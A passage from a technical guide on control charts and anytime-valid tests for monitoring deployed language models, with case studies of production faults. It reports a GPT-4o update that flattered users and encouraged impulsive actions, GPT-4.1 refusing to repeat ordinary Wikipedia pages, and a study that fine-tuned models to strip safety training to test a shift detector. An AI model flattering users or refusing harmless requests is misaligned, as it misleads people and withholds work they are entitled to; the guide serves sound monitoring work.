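EWMA and CUSUM charts are also slow to detect a sudden large fault. If the rate jumps by four sigma, the CUSUM has only about a 10% chance of alarming on the first day, compared with 84% for Rule 1. Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore support running a Shewhart chart alongside an EWMA or CUSUM chart. To keep the combined ARL near 370, each chart needs an ARL of about 740, which requires limits at 3.2 sigma for Rule 1 and h = 5.45 for the CUSUM. This pair takes about 11 days to detect a one-sigma shift and has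 a 79% chance of detecting a four-sigma jump on the first day.

### The case for keeping run rules

Klein conceded that the EWMA chart performed better than either of his rules, but noted that few industries besides chemical processing had adopted such charts. He suspected that people thought the calculations were too complex for the shop floor. Complexity is little reason to avoid the chart when monitoring a language model, because software computes every point.

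A better argument for run rules is that people can check them by eye. A reader can see nine days in a row above the center line on a chart, but has to learn the CUSUM method to interpret a value of 5.6. The pattern can also suggest a type of cause, as Nelson intended, whereas a high EWMA could come from either a drift or a step.

The textbook chapter describes the patterns as useful for working out causes in the baseline period, but recommends EWMA or CUSUM charts for live monitoring, where extra rules give too many false alarms. This division is sensible, and an operator can follow it by letting only the CUSUM and Rule 1 raise alarms and having the software mark Nelson's patterns on the chart for whoever investigates.

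### Limits for autocorrelated series

Autocorrelation is still a problem with EWMA and CUSUM charts. For an AR(1) series, the EWMA's variance is (1 + φ(1 − λ))/(1 − φ(1 − λ)) times the value given by the usual formula. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.25, the limits should be 48% wider. If the operator keeps the usual limits, about 5% of days fall outside them when nothing has changed.

Wider limits can't correct Rule 2, which ignores sigma, so the operator has to lengthen the run. Restoring its usual ARL of at least 511 points takes a run of about twelve for φ = 0.3 and fifteen for φ = 0.5. No published table covers every combination of rules and autocorrelation, but the operator can find suitable settings by simulation. The block bootstrap builds artificial series from the baseline itself:

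1. Cut the baseline into overlapping blocks of, say, fourteen days.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and join them into a long series.
3. Apply the whole rule set and count the points until the first alarm.
4. Repeat several thousand times and average the counts to get the ARL.
5. Widen the limits and lengthen the runs until the ARL reaches the target.

The artificial series keeps most of the autocorrelation because neighbouring days stay together within a block. The joins between blocks break up some runs, so blocks should be longer than the runs that trigger the rules.

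A baseline of 25 days is much too short for this method. Each artificial series contains only those 25 values, each making up about 4% of the points, so Rule 1's simulated alarm rate is either zero or at least about 4% and can't come close to 0.27%. Several hundred points would be better.

With fewer baseline points, the operator can fit an autoregressive model, which predicts each point from earlier ones, and resample its prediction errors instead of the data. New combinations of errors can produce values more extreme than any in the baseline. *An AR sieve bootstrap control chart for autocorrelated process data* reports that this works for small samples and for series that are close to non-stationary. The method still relies on an estimate of autocorrelation, which tends to be too low when the baseline is short.

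### Spacing the points further apart

Plotting less often weakens the autocorrelation. If a daily series has φ = 0.5 and the operator plots every third day, neighbouring plotted points have a correlation of 0.125. Rule 2's ARL rises from about 63 days to about 900, but a run of nine points takes at least 25 days.

Averaging discards less data than skipping days. Weekly averages of the same series have a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.12, and a shift of one daily sigma becomes 1.7 weekly sigmas. With three-sigma limits, the weekly chart would give a false alarm only once in seven years, so the operator can use narrower limits. Limits at 2.35 sigma bring the false-alarm rate back to about one a year and detect the shift in about four weeks, while Rule 1 on the daily points would take at least six. But a weekly chart can't show a sudden fault until the week ends, so the operator should also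 run a daily chart with wide limits.

### Charting residuals

A third method removes the autocorrelation before plotting. The operator fits a time-series model, uses it to predict each point from earlier ones, and charts the prediction errors, or residuals. For an AR(1) series with mean μ, the residual is:

eₜ = (xₜ − μ) − φ(xₜ₋₁ − μ)

If the model is right, the residuals are independent and the usual false-alarm figures apply. The residuals' standard deviation is √(1 − φ²) times that of the original series.

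A residual chart is weak at detecting a lasting shift in the mean. On the first day, the whole shift appears in the residual because the forecast still uses the old level. From the second day, the forecast uses a value that has already shifted, so only a fraction 1 − φ of the shift remains in the residual. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) describes how the chance of detection is high at first and then drops.

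On a residual chart with φ = 0.5, a three-sigma shift has a 68% chance of triggering Rule 1 on the first day, but only about a 10% chance on each later day. A one-sigma shift appears as 1.15 residual sigmas on the first day and 0.58 afterwards, and Rule 1 takes about 124 days on average to detect it. *Comparisons of Control Charts* (Zhang, 1999) warns that a residual chart is sometimes less sensitive than a chart of the original points. It compares the residual chart with an EWMA of the original series designed for autocorrelated data.

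Accumulating the residuals recovers much of the lost sensitivity. A residual CUSUM would detect the one-sigma shift in under 30 days. Jiakang Chen similarly found that an EWMA of residuals detected small shifts faster than a Shewhart chart of residuals and was only slightly worse for large ones. For AR(1) series, the residual EWMA also did better than an ordinary EWMA.

For a residual chart, Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend splitting the baseline, using one part to fit its model and the other to set limits from the model's prediction errors. A 25-day baseline would leave about a dozen days for each, too few for either. A residual chart therefore suits long series of live traffic better than a fixed prompt set that gets a new baseline at every release.

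### Tests that remain valid at every look

All these schemes need a model of the baseline, even if it comes from simulation. Anytime-valid tests need a weaker assumption, and their guarantee holds however often the operator checks the data and whenever they stop.

One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that nothing is wrong. Suppose the operator tolerates up to 1% harmful answers and wants to detect a rise to 2%. A bettor starts with one unit of money. Each harmful answer multiplies it by 2 (0.02/0.01), and each harmless one multiplies it by about 0.99 (0.98/0.99). If the chance of a harmful answer never exceeds 1%, the bettor can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20.

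Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, turn such bets into a control chart. In effect, a new bettor starts with one unit at every observation, and the chart adds up all their money. If L is the multiplier for the latest answer, the total M follows:

Mₜ = Lₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1)

The scheme raises an alarm when M, the bettors' total money, reaches a threshold. While nothing is wrong, the ARL is at least that threshold, because the bettors as a group can't expect to have more money than they put in, which is one unit per observation. If M is at least 370,000 at every alarm, they must have put in at least 370,000 units on average by then, so the ARL is at least 370,000.

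With 1,000 labelled answers a day, that threshold allows at most one false alarm every 370 days on average. If the harmful rate doubles to 2%, the alarm sounds after about 1,800 answers, or just under two days. A daily p-chart with three-sigma limits would take about the same time, but its false-alarm rate is reliable only if answers are independent and the harmful rate is constant.

Confidence sequences offer a related guarantee. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every observation, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only at one sample size fixed in advance. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses a confidence sequence to monitor a deployed model's error rate. The method raises an alarm when the lower bound on the current rate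 exceeds the upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance chosen to exclude changes too small to matter.

This test limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, which is stricter than setting an ARL. But when the rate can vary over time, the test tracks the average since monitoring began, so it reacts slowly to late changes. If a rate stays at 1% for 100 days and then jumps to 2%, the average is only 1.09% after ten more days. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a solution similar to the e-detector, which starts a new test at every point and raises an alarm when any of those tests does.

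### Why a wandering rate still causes alarms

Shin and colleagues' guarantee doesn't require independent data, but some kinds of autocorrelation still violate its conditions. In the example, the guarantee requires that the chance of the next answer being harmful stay at or below 1% *given everything that has happened so far*. If one user has found a jailbreak and tries it ten times, the chance is far above 1% after the first success. Ten harmful answers in a row multiply a bettor's money by 1,024.

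Live traffic breaks the condition more gradually. In the earlier service with 100,000 conversations a day, the true refusal rate averages 1% but varies between days with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Suppose an e-detector uses labels from every conversation, with 1% set as the highest acceptable rate and 1.1% as the rate it is tuned to detect. A single day with a true rate of 1.2% or more, which happens about once in forty days, would trigger an alarm even with the threshold set for one false alarm a year. The rate did exceed 1% that day, but the operator would still consider the alarm false.

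Raising the tolerated rate to 1.3% would prevent nearly all such alarms, but the test would miss a lasting rise from 1.0% to 1.2%. An e-detector is therefore best suited to an absolute limit, such as the maximum tolerable harmful-output rate, where the operator wants an alarm whenever the true rate exceeds the limit, whatever the reason.

### Applications to language models

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used betting to check whether a model had become more toxic. They sent the same prompts to the original and the current model and scored both answers. They then used a small neural network, trained on earlier batches, to bet on how the two sets of scores would differ. The auditor can set a tolerance so that small differences don't count.

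To test the method, they fine-tuned three open-weight models to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each. With the false-alarm probability set at 5%, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. When the model had not changed, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in 24 repeats per model. This is a weak check, because a test with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would pass it about 29% of the time. The mathematical proof is a better reason to trust the 5% limit. To use the test, an operator needs continued access to the original model or a large store of its answers.

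Other studies track refusals without a formal alarm rule. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages, usually every two weeks. They plotted refusal rates in 52 categories and looked for spikes on the charts. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%.

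Each topic had at most ten pages, so the spike probably reflects about four of them. Even if all four changed in the same direction, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.125. The study followed five systems, for a total of 260 series. If each series had one point every two weeks and an ARL of 370, they would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Reducing that to one a year across all series would require an ARL of 6,760 for each.

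Dai and colleagues investigated another spike, in refusals of pages about abortion, by running individual prompts 100 times each. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused to repeat the page "Abortion" 88 times and avoided the request in other ways the other 12 times. It also refused a related page 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular collection, and it never refused a control page about skilled workers. These repeated runs are much stronger evidence than the original spike, and they show that a single run per page can miss frequent refusals.

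Limiting the false-alarm rate matters more when measurements are cheap enough to take often. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that checking a model's interface every hour for unannounced changes would cost about $0.52 a year. Hourly checks add up to 8,760 a year, so a rule with Rule 1's false-alarm rate would give about 24 false alarms a year for each interface.

The unit of the false-alarm rate matters too. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tests monitors that each follow a single conversation and can raise an alarm at any step, and it defines the false-alarm rate as the share of safe conversations flagged. At a 1% rate, a service with 100,000 safe conversations a day would get 1,000 false alarms daily, so these monitors are better suited to triggering an automatic response than a human investigation.

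Anytime-valid methods can also reduce human labelling. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) builds confidence sequences from the labels of several LLM judges and a smaller number of human checks. Its method learns which answers people should check and needed 10.4% fewer human labels than random checking to reach the same precision. Sending people the answers the judges disagreed on did markedly worse than random checking.

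### Matching the scheme to the series

| Series | Scheme | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set, daily, rate well away from 0% and 100% | CUSUM with h = 5.45 and Rule 1 at 3.2 sigma; Nelson's patterns as notes only | Needs an accurate centre line after every release |
| Fixed prompt set whose daily results are autocorrelated | Find the cause first; until then, use limits from simulation | Wider limits may hide the cause |
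| Live traffic, slow changes | Weekly averages, or an EWMA with limits that allow for autocorrelation | Can't separate a change in users from a change in the model |
| Live traffic, sudden faults | Rule 1 on residuals, with weekday effects in the model | Likely to miss a lasting shift after the first day |
| Many subgroup charts | Rule 1 with limits set from the alarm budget | Slow for small shifts |
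| Rare harmful outputs | Number of conversations until the fourth harmful answer | Slow unless the operator labels many conversations |
| Any rate with a maximum tolerable level | E-detector set at that level | Ignores deterioration below the level |
| Past data from a baseline period | Nelson's Rules 1 to 4, read by a person | Autocorrelation produces misleading patterns |
| One score per release | Paired comparison of versions, with no control chart | Says nothing about changes between releases |

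## Testing the scheme on known changes and investigating an alarm

A scheme that looks right can still fail if the baseline period was unusual, the software applies a rule differently than intended, or the judge misses the change. The operator can find many of these problems by testing the scheme on stored data before anyone relies on it.

### A trial on past data

In a replay, the operator feeds past points to the scheme one at a time, using limits set only from earlier data, and counts the alarms in a period with no known change. This can expose a badly wrong scheme. Rule 1 should give 0.27 false alarms on average in 100 days, and the chance of three or more is about 0.3%, so three would be good evidence of autocorrelation or a wrong sigma.

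A replay without alarms is much weaker evidence. If 200 days pass without an alarm, the true ARL could still be as low as 67 days, at 95% confidence. The operator would need about 1,100 days without an alarm to rule out an ARL below 370 days, so they still have to estimate the false-alarm rate mainly by simulation.

To measure detection delay, the operator adds artificial changes to the same data:

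1. Choose a change that would matter to users, such as five extra refusals per 1,000 harmless prompts, and convert it to sigmas.
2. Pick a start day at random and change the labels of individual answers from that day on.
3. Run the scheme and count the points up to the first alarm. An alarm before the start day is a false alarm, not an early detection.
4. Repeat with other start days and other sizes, and record how often the data ran out before any alarm.

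To simulate a known change, relabelling individual answers is better than adding a constant to the daily rate, because the counts stay whole numbers and the rate stays below 100%. In the earlier set of 1,000 prompts, where sigma was 2.24 refusals, recording refusals for five prompts that the model always answers shifts the count by 2.2 sigma. The results should include trials that end without an alarm, because averaging only the trials that raise one makes the detection delay look too short.

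The standard deviation of Rule 1's detection delays is about equal to their mean, so a trial with 30 start days estimates the mean with a standard error of about 18% of its value, or more if the stretches of data overlap. The CUSUM and Rule 1 pair suggested for a daily fixed prompt set should take about 11 days to detect a one-sigma shift. If the trial average is 20 days, the operator has probably set sigma too high.

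Edited labels test the chart but not the judge, the logging or the people who receive the alarm. To test those, the operator can copy the deployment, add a system prompt instruction that makes it more cautious, and send it the fixed prompts for a few days.

Artificial data needs clear marking. Żatuchin (2026) had to replace or withdraw several results from the first version of *The Dice Roll Method*, which describes a protocol for sending the same prompt to a model many times, because the analysis notebook had overwritten the real study data with synthetic data it had generated.

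### Behaviour that nobody was measuring

Real faults are messier than artificial shifts. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have described several of their own faults in enough detail for readers to work out whether a control chart would have helped.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had run offline evaluations, safety tests and a small A/B test before launch. The results generally looked good, though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI watched usage and user feedback over the weekend, recognised the problem by Sunday, changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday.

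A chart of refusals or harmful answers would probably have stayed in control. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm caused by malicious users, which is a different failure from flattery. The share of thumbs-up ratings might have risen, because the A/B test users liked the update, so an operator watching only for a fall would have missed the change.

A sycophancy score on fixed prompts would have been the right metric, but OpenAI could have used it to compare the two versions before launch, without a chart. After launch there was little time to detect the change, and Rule 2 needs nine daily points. A CUSUM with h = 5.45 would have given an alarm by the third day only if three equal daily scores were more than 2.3 sigma above the centre line. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week, so even three days included a great many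 conversations.

A harmless verbal habit is a cleaner example because it is easy to count. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen the word a few times asked colleagues to include it in their check. Nobody had a reason to chart the word's frequency, though a chart would have shown the rise.

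After GPT-5.4 used the word "goblin" even more, OpenAI grouped responses by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. OpenAI traced the overuse to a training reward for that personality.

### Faults in a small share of requests

Three separate faults caused the trouble with Anthropic's serving software in August 2025, as Sam McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration.

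Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations didn't capture the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident record, credits detailed user reports with helping the company find the faults.

The routing fault began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If it turned one in ten of those answers from a pass into a failure, the pass rate would have fallen by 0.08 percentage points. That is about a third of a sigma even on a fixed prompt set with a sigma of 0.22 points, so the chart would probably have raised no alarm for weeks.

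On August 29, a routine change in load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers. The 16% peak came in a single hour on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). On the same assumption, the pass rate in that hour would be 1.6 points lower, or about seven sigma. A run at the right time could therefore have raised an alarm shortly before Anthropic deployed its first fixes on September 2. User reports also rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the load-balancing change.

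The service an operator used to reach the model could matter more than the choice of chart. The misrouted share of requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. An operator who sent 1,000 prompts a day through Vertex AI for a month would have expected at most about 0.1 affected requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, and their follow-up messages were likely to reach the same wrong server. A test set of single prompts would miss this repeated misrouting because it has no follow-ups.

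A separate count of the stray characters would have made them easier to detect. English answers should almost never contain Thai by accident, so a few cases are enough for an alarm, but a general quality score could hide them. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

### Faults outside the monitored route

Anthropic's next published case came in April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the products built around the model:

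- On March 4, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to reduce delays.
- On March 26, it introduced a fault that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour.
- On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction that limited the length of answers.

Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and the company found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

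None of the three changes affected the API, so an operator who sent fixed prompts through it would have seen a normal chart. Sending single prompts through Claude Code would also have missed the deleted reasoning, because that fault occurred only in resumed sessions.

The length limits did affect ordinary tasks. When Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means three percentage points, Rule 1 would have had about a 50% chance of detecting the drop each day on a chart with a sigma of 1 point. With a sigma of 3 points, detection would have taken six weeks on average, but Anthropic removed the limits after four days.

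These cases suggest harder trials than a clean shift in every answer:

| Artificial change | Documented counterpart | What the trial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Make one in ten answers fail in 1% of requests, then in 16% after three weeks | Sonnet 4 routing fault | Sensitivity to a partial fault |
| Put foreign characters into a few stored answers | Anthropic's output corruption | Whether the judge marks them as faulty |
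| Delete earlier reasoning from a session resumed after an hour | Claude Code fault of March 2026 | Whether the test set includes such sessions |
| Change the rate in one group with 2.5% of traffic | "Nerdy" personality | Whether the subgroup charts are fine enough |
| Make answers more flattering but no more harmful | GPT-4o update | Whether any metric covers the behaviour |

Complaints helped reveal all of these faults, so the complaint rate is worth charting separately. An operator could plot complaints per 1,000 conversations and estimate sigma from the measured variation. The series will probably be autocorrelated, though, since one widely shared post can produce days of complaints about a model that hasn't changed.

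### Independent trackers

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in an early and widely discussed study of changing models. Comparing two dates can show that versions differ, but unlike daily tracking, it can't show how much a score varies when nothing has changed.

MarginLab tracks Claude Code's pass rate on 50 cases a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change in the pass rate has to reach about 13.8% to be statistically significant with one day of results (50 cases), 4.8% with a week (350 cases) and 2.3% with four weeks (1,400 cases).

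The daily threshold matches a 95% binomial margin for a pass rate near 55%. If the binomial formula held, the pass rate would cross it by chance on one day in twenty, or about 18 days a year, not counting false alarms from the weekly and monthly tests. If the tracker repeats the same tasks, the results vary less than the formula predicts, so false alarms are rarer but the thresholds are wider than necessary.

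A three-point drop like the one Anthropic found is smaller than the daily and weekly thresholds. The four-week threshold is small enough to catch a lasting drop of that size, but a drop lasting only four days would lower the 28-day average by just 0.4 points. Running 1,400 cases every day would solve this but cost 28 times as much.

MarginLab also records running time, tool calls, token use and cost. These could have been more useful than the pass rate in March 2026, because a model that reasons less should use fewer tokens, and the drop might be large compared with the daily variation in token use.

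Żatuchin recommends a different check for unannounced changes to a model that keeps the same version name. The operator scores answers from two separate periods and uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the full distributions of scores, not just the averages.

The chance of detecting a change also depends on the number of repeated runs. In Żatuchin's simulations, five runs per prompt gave only a 15–19% chance of detecting a large difference, and it took 15 to 25 runs to reach 80%. These figures come from answers that recommend brands, and a company affiliated with Żatuchin uses the protocol in a commercial product. An operator should use a pilot to estimate how many runs are needed for refusals.

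### How likely an alarm is to be true

*Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, by Jacob Anhøj, reports a simulation of 2,000 charts of 24 points each. Half were stable, and in the other half the mean shifted by two standard deviations for the last twelve points. Anhøj applied two run rules, one for unusually long runs on one side of the centre line and one for unusually few crossings of it. They flagged 885 of the 1,000 shifted charts and 73 of the 1,000 stable ones.

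The rules flag 88.5% of shifted charts and 7.3% of stable ones. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a positive likelihood ratio of about 12. Multiplying the odds of a shift before an alarm by this ratio gives the odds after it. If 5% of charts have a real shift, the odds before an alarm are 5 to 95, or 0.053. After an alarm they are 0.64, a probability of 39%, so most alarms would be false.

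| Charts with a real shift | Alarms that are true | Charts without an alarm that hold a shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 39% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 75% | 3% |
| 50% | 92% | 11% |

The same alarm is therefore much stronger evidence of a real change in the week after a provider changes its safeguards than in a quiet month, and the absence of an alarm in that week is weaker evidence that nothing has changed.

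Nelson's Rules 1 to 4 would flag about 15% of stable charts of this length if the points were independent and normal. Even if the rules caught every shifted chart, their likelihood ratio would be below 7, and only about a quarter of alarms would be true when 5% of charts contain a shift. With Anhøj's rules, the share of alarms that are true would fall from 39% to about 18% if autocorrelation tripled the share of stable charts flagged. Shifts smaller than two standard deviations would also lower it, because the rules would catch fewer of them.

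### Order of checks after an alarm

If the alarm concerns serious harm, the operator should limit the damage before looking for the cause. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o by changing the system prompt on Sunday night, because the full rollback took about 24 hours. The investigation can then start with the measurement, which is cheap to check, and work towards the model:

1. Judge: use the current judge to relabel the stored answers that people have labelled, and the answers from the last few normal days. If the labels change, so has the judge.
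2. Test set: confirm that the run sent every prompt once, with the usual wording, and didn't count errors or empty answers as refusals.
3. Traffic mix: for live traffic, calculate the rate within each category of request and combine the results using the baseline shares. If the combined rate is normal, the users have changed and the model probably hasn't.
4. Serving software: compare the date of the change with the log of system prompts, safeguards, API versions, hardware and routing.
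5. Model version: check the model ID and the provider's announcements.
6. Fresh sample: run the fixed prompts again several times, or label new conversations.
7. Old version: run it beside the current one on the same day and with the same judge, and apply the paired test.

Checking the judge includes checking the code that processes its labels. Żatuchin found that a field in one dataset, used in a test for drift, counted how often the word "Research" appeared in each answer, and a chart of that field could have looked plausible.

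The serving software usually takes longest to check. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints that its coding agent, Codex, had become worse. The main product metrics showed no immediate evidence of a decline. To narrow the possible causes, staff removed more than 60 feature flags, which switch parts of the software on or off. They also moved every employee to the same setup as outside users, then ran evaluations on each type of hardware, every client version since 0.40 and two months of prompt changes.

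The team found slightly worse results on some older hardware and a fault that made answers switch language in less than 0.25% of sessions. It also found that a software change had added two newline characters to each request, but further analysis showed no effect on performance. A difference in the log is therefore only a possible cause until a test links it to the metric. The team found no single large cause and concluded that several smaller problems and gradual changes in behaviour had combined.

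A fresh sample is quick to collect from a fixed prompt set, and software can start collecting it as soon as the alarm sounds. In the example with a sigma of 2.24 refusals, the average of ten new runs has a standard error of 0.71. A lasting two-sigma shift would put that average more than five standard errors from the old centre line, even allowing for the error in a 25-day baseline.

A fresh sample can look normal even when the alarm was real. Anthropic's token-selection fault was intermittent, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. The operator should keep the original answers and their request IDs, and repeat the sample at the same hour of day as the alarm.

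Rerunning the old version helps to show whether the model or something around it caused the alarm. If only the new version has shifted from its stored results, the cause is probably the model or something configured specifically for it. If both have shifted, the cause is more likely the judge, a shared safeguard or the serving software. If the provider has retired the old version, only its stored answers remain, and scoring them again can reveal a change in the judge but not in the serving software.

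### Alarm fatigue and the cost of a missed rise

Staff who keep investigating alarms and finding nothing may start to skip some of them. Skipping half at random doubles the average time until somebody acts, from about six days to almost thirteen for a two-sigma shift under Rule 1. Widening the limits to 3.2 sigma also halves the number of false alarms, but it increases the delay to only about nine days because it removes mostly the weaker alarms. If the team can't investigate every alarm, it should give the scheme a smaller false-alarm budget instead of skipping alarms.

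Investigating a false alarm usually takes only a few hours, but a missed rise in harm does more damage every day until someone notices it. If a service has 100,000 conversations a day, one in 10,000 of them harmful, and that rate rises fivefold, each day of delay adds 40 harmful conversations. When 39% of alarms are true, finding one real change takes about 2.6 investigations on average. Investigating every alarm is therefore worthwhile if missing a real change is worse than doing that much work, and for serious harms it will nearly always be far worse.

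This difference in consequences justifies different limits on the two sides of a harm chart. For a roughly normal metric, moving the upper limit from 3 sigma to 2.5 cuts the average delay in detecting a two-sigma rise from 6.3 days to 3.2. It also raises the false alarm rate on that side from one in 741 days to one in 161. The faster detection is worth the extra false alarms on one or two important charts, but twenty charts would together produce a false alarm about every eight days.

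The operator should record whether each alarm proved true, false or unexplained. False and unexplained alarms should be counted separately, since an unexplained alarm may be a real fault that nobody has found. If eight of the first 20 alarms were true, the estimated share of true alarms is 40%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 64%. The operator can also occasionally introduce an artificial shift into the live system to measure how long the team takes to act on an alarm. Only one person should know about the shift, and that person must be able to call off the response.
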